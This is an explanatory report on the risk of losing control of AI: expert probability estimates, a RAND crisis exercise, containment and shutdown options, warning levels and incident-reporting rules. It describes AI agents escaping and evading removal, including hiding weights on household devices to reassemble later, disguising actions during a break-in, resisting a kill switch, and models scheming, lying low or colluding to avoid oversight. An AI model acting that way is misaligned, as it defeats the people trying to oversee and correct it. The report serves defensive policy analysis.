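The experts did not rate AI pursuing its own goals among the five most severe risks, or among the five that stayed above 10% when they assumed cost-effective countermeasures. Both lists included weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems, a category that probably overlaps with loss of control.

The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. These percentages are shares of the researchers and don't show how likely each outcome is. For example, a researcher who saw a 70% chance of great benefits and a 20% chance of extinction could reasonably have answered "good".

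### The same percentage for different events

Individual estimates attract more attention than surveys but are even harder to compare. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate could also cover outcomes that humanity survives, such as a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war that doesn't kill most people.

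Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", an important qualification for anyone dealing with an AI that has escaped today.

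Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. MIRI cites two earlier figures from Hinton: 10% within 20 years, which he would give to governments, and more than 50% for "the existential threat". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

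| Who | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | No date given |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Hinton, to the BBC | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction | Without an aggressive near-term policy response |
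| AI Impacts' respondents, 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | About 3% | Human extinction from AI | This century |
| MIT-led study | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 |

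The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict the future, and IDM reports the figure from its tournament.

The estimates by Musk, Amodei, Hubinger and MIRI's leadership average about 36%, but this average is not the probability of any single outcome. Hubinger's 10% is more alarming than the 10% from AI Impacts' respondents because his covers only deaths in the next ten years, while theirs includes disempowerment at any time. The threshold in the MIT-led study is much lower: a loss of $100 billion, which is 1/5,500 of the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues assigned to extinction.

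Even careful reporting can change the event being estimated. The Los Angeles Times' article gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it has "this decade", which would bring the deadline forward by about six years. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the September debate, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That wording gives no probability, but his own estimate was 10% within the next ten years, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

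### The chance of escape and the chance of harm afterwards

For a catastrophe that begins with an AI escaping control, the probability has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(control is lost) × P(catastrophe, if control is lost)

Suppose one expert sees an 11% chance that people will lose control of an advanced AI, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall estimate of catastrophe from losing control is about 10%. Another expert puts those chances at 50% and 20%, which also gives 10%. The two would give the same answer in a survey, but the first thinks an escaped AI would very likely cause a catastrophe, while the second thinks it probably wouldn't.

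Most surveys ask for the product of the two factors. One version of AI Impacts' 2023 question, which appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), came closer to separating them by naming "human inability to control" AI as the cause of the disaster. But it still asked how likely people were to lose control and then suffer extinction or disempowerment. None of the surveys described here asks how likely those outcomes would be if people had already lost control.

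The five-way spread doesn't show how likely each outcome is once control is lost either. It assumes that very capable machines exist, but not that they are out of control, and much of the probability on good outcomes presumably belongs to AI that does what people want. Suppose a respondent gives 9% to extremely bad outcomes. If she thinks people will lose control in 30% of cases, at most 30% of those cases can end extremely badly (0.09 ÷ 0.30), but if she thinks they will lose control in 9% of cases, all of those might. Unless we know how likely she thinks loss of control is, her answer is compatible with almost any view of what an uncontrolled AI would do.

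Some of the 9% may reflect dangers other than loss of control. For example, a person could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Most respondents to the Cybernews survey thought the main dangers came from how people use AI and how its spread affects society.

Paul Christiano's recent warning is mostly about the first factor. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control could happen without anyone dying. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction is closer to the second factor, but it is one person's guess and assumes that AIs have already taken over.

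The second factor can't be a single number because it depends on which AI is out of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were out of control for days without causing a catastrophe, but a superintelligence might do more harm. A useful survey would describe several escapes, such as one coding agent on a rented server or thousands of copies of a leading model that can earn money. For each escape, experts would divide their probability among no significant effect, benefit, limited harm and catastrophe.

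### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

With a response rate of 10%, the people who did not reply could change the result a great deal. If those who replied averaged 18% and everyone else would have averaged 2%, the true mean would be 3.6%. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but it could not check whether the people who never answered held different opinions.

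The sample may also miss people who know the newest systems best. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. In the MIT-led study, only nine of the participants who gave an employer worked at such companies. Having so few of them could bias the results either way, since they see unreleased models but also have money and careers at stake. The Straits Times notes that critics dismiss dire predictions as marketing. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims instead that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

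*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of visitors to a discussion of extinction at Harvard. Before the event began, they answered a version of AI Impacts' question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The gap may not be due only to who chose to attend, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

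Knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its long-term effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that very few of AI Impacts' respondents had thought about long-term effects at length. Surveying only specialists in AI risk would also bias the results, because many of them presumably chose the subject out of worry. The same commenter makes a good case that non-response distorts the absolute numbers more than comparisons between questions.

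The wording of a question affects experts' estimates in ways that can't all be reasonable. AI Impacts replies to critics in its *FAQ* that four different questions about extinction-like outcomes gave similar medians in 2023, 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The 10% came from the question that mentioned human inability to control AI, even though a disaster with that cause can't be more likely than a disaster from AI with any cause. Different people answered the specific and general questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

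When AI researchers can name their own worries, they seldom choose extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that thousands of free-text answers mostly described more immediate, social concerns. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still spend more time worrying about unemployment.

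Forecasts can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute presented one result from LEAP, its standing panel on AI, as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected this after criticism, as a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* describes. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be sure that progress would be slow and still expect a few colleagues to disagree.

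### Poor records and wide disagreement

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so the best available check on experts' forecasts is how well they have predicted AI progress. Portfolio gives the year by which respondents to AI Impacts surveys thought machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The estimate became 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Revising a forecast after surprising news is sensible, but such a large revision suggests that the earlier answers were based on little knowledge of what was coming.

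The answers also conflict. In the 2024 round, the date for a 50% chance of AI automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for a 50% chance of it outdoing people at every task. Zvi thinks a similar gap in 2023 made no sense and recommends largely ignoring the later date. Perhaps respondents imagined laws or customs that would keep people in their jobs, but Portfolio says the survey researchers aren't sure what explains the gap.

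Forecasters disagree even about when AI will reach a measurable milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, three groups predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other subjects, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

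In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of AI Impacts' 2024 respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment between 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split when it asked 50 Nordic researchers about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%, some researchers thought it was low, and others said too little was known to give a number.

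In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims have to be testable. Her objection is strong against the numbers, because everyone still being alive in 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger, who put the chance of survival as high as 90%. It is weaker against the reasons behind the numbers, since researchers can test whether models deceive their operators or resist shutdown.

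A low estimate is not necessarily a reason to do less, because it may depend on others acting. One of Hanania's readers suggests that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology before it becomes dangerous. MIRI, by contrast, explicitly assumes no such response in its figure of over 90%.

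## What governments could do, and what it would cost

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to see how American officials might respond to an uncontrolled AI and what they would lack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each lasting two hours with room for 10 to 16 players. The players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council that had to advise the president.

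### Rehearsing the first week

In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories, "without known motives". The agents don't communicate with anyone.

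The response players wanted depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the agents were acting alone, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

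Players therefore asked for faster ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests this won't be easy. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own tests, two days longer than the exercise allows, even though it could search its own agents' records.

Players also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Even these steps can do harm, since isolating a data centre can cut off a hospital that uses it. Players said they didn't know how much harm their emergency measures would do.

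The players found many other gaps. They had no list of the infrastructure to unplug first, and doubted that the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that both sides had set up in advance. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were planning to use. In two runs, they discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians should be ready to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

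Once they knew they faced an AI, players in every run wanted to attack it, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand its motives better so that they could communicate with it, but nobody had a way to attack the AI or to learn more about its motives.

An exercise like this can identify missing tools, but it is bad at showing whether they would work. RAND wrote the scenario in advance, so the agents did not adapt to anything the players did. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run. Because the scenario opens with 26 deaths, no player had to decide what to do about an uncontrolled AI that had hurt nobody. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which some players can trace the attack quickly, which would at least test whether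 attribution helps as much as players expect.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher offers the kind of plan that the players lacked. He sorts responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt, and gives different measures for accidental and adversarial loss of control:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **0:** disrupts one data centre at most | Automatic off switches, sealed test environments, steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of another AI as a countermeasure |
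| **1:** restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a country, division of its networks into separate parts | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| **2:** shuts down infrastructure widely | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting of links between them | Shutdown of power and production |

Even the mildest class can follow a damaging incident. Gruetzemacher's example is an agent that spreads malware from a data centre until somebody detects and stops it. This resembles what happened at OpenAI in July.

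For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a measurement leaves its safe range. The same idea suits a group of AI agents that interact too quickly for anyone to follow, because disconnecting them from each other ends the trouble. He wants the breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged breaker disconnects the systems behind it.

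Automatic responses can be set off by false alarms. Suppose a circuit breaker checks a system once an hour and trips wrongly once in 10,000 checks. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would trip wrongly about 0.9 times. That is tolerable if it pauses one company's agents for ten minutes, but not if it turns off a country's electricity. For this reason, Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2.

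Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an AI that resists with escalation, an idea he borrows from nuclear strategy. Authorities begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones only with approval from higher up. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, since lifting it early would give an intelligent opponent another chance. The drawback is that getting approval takes time. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes and before it sets up copies elsewhere. A government that spends this period waiting for approval may lose its best opportunity to stop the AI.

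The scheme depends on knowing whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell. He also doesn't cover detection, verification or the international coordination that a widespread incident would need. The players in RAND's second turn knew they faced AI agents but still could not have confidently chosen a column of the table.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

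Gruetzemacher proposes a rule of proportion. A government should resort to a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage those measures would do. This is a useful guard against overreaction, but it would make a poor trigger if officials counted only the damage already done, because no shutdown can undo that. They need to compare the cost with the harm still to come. A shutdown is worth ordering, on average, if

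share of future damage prevented × future damage expected > cost of the shutdown

If a shutdown would cost $50 billion and prevent half of the remaining damage, it is worth the cost only if the expected remaining damage exceeds $100 billion. An attack that has caused $200 billion in damage but is over doesn't meet this test. An AI that hasn't caused any damage yet might meet it, if there is good evidence that it is about to.

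Gruetzemacher warns that supply chains could fail if digital networks were down for days, and that Class 2 measures would probably affect the medicine, food and water of billions of people. He therefore thinks governments should prepare for the shutdowns they might order by securing food and medicine supplies and adding spare power capacity. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown in time if they knew it was survivable.

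He also wants to make some kinds of takeover physically difficult. Robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic permission built into their hardware. Power stations could have off switches that only a person on site could operate. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligent AI could not get round, so engineers wouldn't have to outthink it. But the AI could still persuade somebody to renew the permission or leave the switch alone.

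Gruetzemacher expects this preparation to deter an AI that is considering a takeover, because the AI would be less sure of winning. Deterrence works only if the AI makes such calculations and believes that people would carry out the shutdown. It may not work on an AI that is about to be replaced, which has less to lose. The spare generators would be worth having even if deterrence failed.

### Before the systems come back on

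Containing an AI does not remove it. If authorities reconnect a network while a copy is still on it, they may have to contain it again. Gruetzemacher therefore makes neutralising the threat a separate step, which must come before anyone lifts the containment.

Removing an uncontrolled AI after an accident may be as simple as closing the channel its agents were using to coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should then restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Removal is much harder if the AI has prepared for it. In his example, an AI hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their measures, it puts the AI back together. The restored AI would be very slow, and the plan would require many stolen passwords, but even a program as simple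 as Mirai could reinfect a router after a restart cleared it.

Officials can't confirm that a hidden AI is gone just by waiting, because a dormant copy and a deleted one look the same from outside. The surest methods Gruetzemacher mentions are replacing the affected equipment or leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely, and he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. Every day of checking adds to the cost. At some point officials would have to reconnect the networks without being certain, and they would do better to agree beforehand on how much evidence is enough.

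### Nuclear explosions in space

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of extinction, examines three last resorts. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe at any moment. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. He therefore leaves out cutting the power to a data centre or a region, which he thinks would probably be a better option whenever authorities know which sites to target.

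The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin a small component. Buildings weaken it. Metal walls without windows would cut the field to a tenth:

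(50,000 V/m ÷ 10) × 0.01 m = 50 V

The way large computing facilities are built may protect them especially well, so the most likely targets could survive an electromagnetic pulse that wrecked the power lines supplying them.

A single explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would experience less than half of the maximum field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would get more than three quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

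(0.10 × 150,000,000 km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Covering the contiguous United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Each one changes the upper atmosphere, so the next would work less well until the atmosphere recovered. The explosions would therefore have to be spaced out, but nobody knows how long the recovery would take.

Vermeer argues that the plan could work only if four assumptions held:

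- The pulses would damage enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it.
- Other nuclear powers would not strike back.

Nobody can test the first assumption without setting off a real pulse. The third is just as doubtful, because an AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than a society without electricity. Other governments would also see dozens of American warheads in flight, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer reasonably concludes that the option may not be viable. Warning other governments might make retaliation less likely, but it would also slow down a plan whose main attraction is speed.

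### Switching off the internet

An internet shutdown could stop an AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central switch, but Vermeer describes three ways to disrupt it.

The most thorough way to shut down the internet would be to attack the system that directs its traffic. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If all the largest "backbone" companies withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and no published list of them exists. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

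The United States could more easily disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because many computers keep temporary copies of the records, the effect would build up gradually, and most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But software can connect without the names, so an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could keep operating while the people trying to stop it lost access to their email.

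Governments could also disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, so Vermeer thinks disconnecting them all is infeasible. But disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. According to one 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of the world's internet traffic passed through data centres in a single county in Virginia.

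Slowing the internet would hamper an AI's efforts to copy itself far more than its efforts to coordinate existing copies. Suppose an AI's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying them would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second. A short message with instructions for an existing copy would still arrive in a fraction of a second. A slowdown would therefore be most useful early on, before the AI had many copies to coordinate.

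Any method a government chose would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water plants. It would not delete any copies of the AI, so people would have to find and remove them afterwards, and organise that work without the internet.

### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the AI and delete them. An early program called Reaper did the same to copies of Creeper, but Creeper did not resist deletion, as an advanced AI might.

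A hunter AI would need enough independence to beat an unrestrained opponent, but its makers would also need to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects that they may not be able to do both. The hunter would have one important advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to steal its computing power. If computing power decides such a contest, that advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter.

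The hunter would also have to recognise its target. This would be hard if the escaped AI were a copy of a popular model, because thousands of companies might be running the same weights legitimately. Even Welchia, which had only one known worm to delete, did harm.

Vermeer calls such tools highly speculative but still considers them more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests a layered defence that starts with them, then restricts the internet, and uses nuclear pulses only as a last resort. Restricting the internet could hinder the tools, however, because they need a working network to reach their targets. Gruetzemacher would use them later, to remove an AI that authorities had already contained, because a shutdown can cut the AI off from power or computers more quickly.

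Vermeer concludes that none of the three offers a reliable defence against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Governments that had planned together beforehand could rely more on local measures that did less damage. But he thinks the lack of good options is mainly a reason to prevent the situation.

### Warnings and the duty to report

Prevention depends on noticing trouble early. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour. It also defines six warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated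 incidents in products that people use. At level 3 the incidents form a pattern, at level 4 they are widespread or have caused measurable harm, and at level 5 control has broken down and large-scale harm is occurring.

The levels depend on both where a sign appeared and how serious it was, and these can suggest different levels. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which suggests level 1, but they caused measurable harm and sometimes disguised what they were doing, which suggests level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who published before the break-in, take no position on the current level. A single system that shows two of the signs can also qualify for level 3, so an AI that copied itself to a rented server and then sat idle might rank as a "high" risk without having harmed anyone. That is reasonable for a warning system, provided officials don't read the level as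 a measure of damage.

A warning is of limited use if nobody knows how to respond. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach among companies to escalating problems. They recommend that developers rehearse their procedures, that governments share information and track large computing resources, and that employees have a protected way to raise concerns. They also ask governments to consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents.

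Some governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the loss-of-control category would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt.

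The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying Code of Practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. A company following the Code would therefore probably have to report an escaped AI even if the AI had done nothing since escaping. Governments need reports of harmless escapes as well as harmful ones to learn how often escapes are harmless.

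Reporting is also one of the less controversial measures. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of law and policy over three rounds. The experts favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They thought the least promising options were mandatory audits, mandatory standards and restrictions on who may develop AI. They grew more sceptical of most options as the rounds went on, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

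These answers date from January and February 2025, before the incidents of 2026 made AI safety a subject for presidents and the UN Security Council. They also concern preventing catastrophes, so they offer little evidence about emergency powers. A low rating may partly reflect doubt that Congress would pass a measure, rather than doubt that it would work.

### What the companies are preparing for

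AI companies would be the first to know about many escapes, and they are making plans too. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints an October 2026 Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

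According to Ya Libnan, this planning is mainly about the public and political reaction, particularly educating members of Congress before they write laws in a hurry. That may be sensible, since a frightened legislature could easily pass expensive and useless laws. It also serves the companies, which want to shape whatever rules follow. It does not help an official who urgently needs to know which data centre to disconnect. The companies may have technical plans that Axios did not describe. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

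The forecast deserves some caution, because the people making it are unnamed and know more about the AI industry than about power grids. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* also quotes a sceptic, Greg Notch of the security company Expel. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, an idea Notch called "far-fetched".

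A proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both American parties and parts of the industry. The switch would help with a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but much less with models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy could remove it. It could also fail on a company's own machines. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause its testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

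### Which measures depend on the AI's aims

Many of these measures would be useful whatever an uncontrolled AI was trying to do. Others make sense only if it resists removal or threatens people's survival.

| Measure | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and faster attribution | With any AI | Staff time, and some disclosure of company secrets |
| Backups and manual controls for essential services | With any AI | Money spent on equipment that may never be needed |
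| Pausing or isolating particular systems | With any AI that nobody can direct | Loss of whatever the systems were doing |
| National restrictions on networks or computing | When an AI is spreading and likely to do great damage | Broken supply chains and lost income |
| Hunter AI, and checks for hidden copies | When an AI resists or evades removal | A second AI that may escape control, and longer shutdowns |
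| Wide power shutdowns or nuclear pulses | When an AI threatens people's survival and nothing milder would stop it | Mass deaths, and possibly nuclear war |

The harsher measures could be justified even if an AI meant no harm. If an AI evaded a shutdown to keep a flood-warning service running, engineers would still need to look for hidden copies. If an AI's industry was making the planet uninhabitable as a by-product, the case for shutting off the power would be as strong as if the AI hated people.

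Against a truly hostile AI, governments would mainly need secrecy and suspicion. Officials would need to communicate without the AI overhearing, and would have to treat its silence or offers of help as possible tricks. Threats might work if the AI believed them and cared about the outcome. If the AI were instead an agent stuck in a faulty loop, these measures would waste time that an engineer could spend ending the process.

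Even a mild measure against a helpful AI can do serious harm, for example if a city has come to rely on an escaped agent for its flood defences. Manual controls, and engineers who still know how to use them, would let the city switch the agent off safely. They would be just as useful if the agent turned out to be hostile or broke down.

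## How to choose a response when the AI's aims are unknown

Suppose an AI agent has left its developer's control and is running on rented servers in several countries. It has hurt nobody, and its aims are unknown. Officials can watch it, isolate the servers they know about, or order a wide shutdown of networks and data centres. They might also be right to do nothing, unlike the players in RAND's exercise, who were responding to a deadly attack.

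### A worked example

This example uses invented costs, in billions of dollars:

| Response | Harmless AI | Helpful AI | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | −5 | 1,000 |
| Isolate | 10 | 15 | 710 |
| Wide shutdown | 400 | 405 | 500 |

A negative cost is a benefit. Isolation costs 10 and a shutdown costs 400, whatever the AI is like. Stopping a helpful AI costs another 5, because some people have come to rely on it. A hostile AI does 1,000 of damage if nobody stops it. With isolation, 70% of that damage still occurs, because officials don't know about every server. With a shutdown, 10% does. An AI that would do equal damage as a by-product also belongs in the hostile column, because its victims would lose just as much.

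The expected cost of a response is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. Let p be the chance that the AI is hostile, and suppose there is a 10% chance that it is helpful. The expected costs are then:

- 1,000p − 0.5 for watching
- 700p + 10.5 for isolating
- 100p + 400.5 for a wide shutdown

Isolating the AI is better than watching it once p, the chance of hostility, exceeds 11 ÷ 300, or about 3.7%. A shutdown is better than isolating only when p exceeds 390 ÷ 600, or 65%. Officials who put the chance of hostility at 5% would therefore isolate the AI, at an expected cost of 45.5, compared with 49.5 for watching and 405.5 for a shutdown. Isolating is the best choice at such a low probability because it costs little, even though it doesn't work very well.

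Officials may not trust any figure for p. They could instead choose the response with the least bad worst case. That is the shutdown, which can't cost more than 500, while isolation can cost 710 and watching 1,000. But this rule ignores probability altogether, so it would have them order the same shutdown if there were one chance in a million that the AI was hostile. A milder rule is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is how much more a response costs than the best response would have cost in the same case:

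| Response | Harmless AI | Helpful AI | Hostile AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Isolate | 10 | 20 | 210 | 210 |
| Wide shutdown | 400 | 410 | 0 | 410 |

By this rule, officials should isolate the AI.

These answers depend heavily on how much damage a hostile AI could do. If the damage is L instead of 1,000, and isolation and shutdown let through the same shares of it as before, a shutdown beats isolation when

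p > 390 ÷ 0.6L

| Hostile loss (L), in billions of dollars | Isolating beats watching above | Shutdown beats isolating above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 6.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.037% | 0.65% |
| 550,000 (Stix and colleagues' figure for extinction) | 0.007% | 0.12% |

The regret rule also switches to a shutdown once L passes about 1,333. Two officials who agree about everything the AI has done could therefore give opposite advice, because one is picturing a ruined power grid and the other extinction. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of hostility from a 1% chance, but officials can learn something about L. The developer has probably tested the AI's abilities, and those tests are a better guide to what it can do than any available evidence is to its aims.

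The example also assumes that a shutdown works well. If the AI had already hidden copies of itself, so that 50% of the damage still occurred after a shutdown instead of 10%, no level of suspicion would justify a shutdown at L = 1,000. At L = 100,000, the level of suspicion needed to justify it would rise from 0.65% to 1.95%.

### Why waiting teaches little

Officials might hope that a few quiet months would reveal whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose a non-hostile AI has a 95% chance of getting through a month without any alarming incident. A hostile one that is lying low, as in the treacherous turn, might manage it 90% of the time. If officials start with a 5% suspicion, then after one quiet month it should be

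(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.7%

It would take six such months to bring the suspicion just below 3.7%, where watching becomes the better choice. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes each month is an independent test. An AI that has decided to wait until it has more computers will probably be quiet next month for the same reason it was quiet this month, so the later months provide even less evidence than the first.

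The AI may also have reasons to stay quiet that have nothing to do with its own prospects. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model that has no hope of escaping but keeps pretending to be aligned, because being discovered would make people watch later models more closely. It might do this even for a successor with different goals, if it expected the successor to return the favour. This requires a lot of trust between AIs that may never meet, so it is less likely than simple caution.

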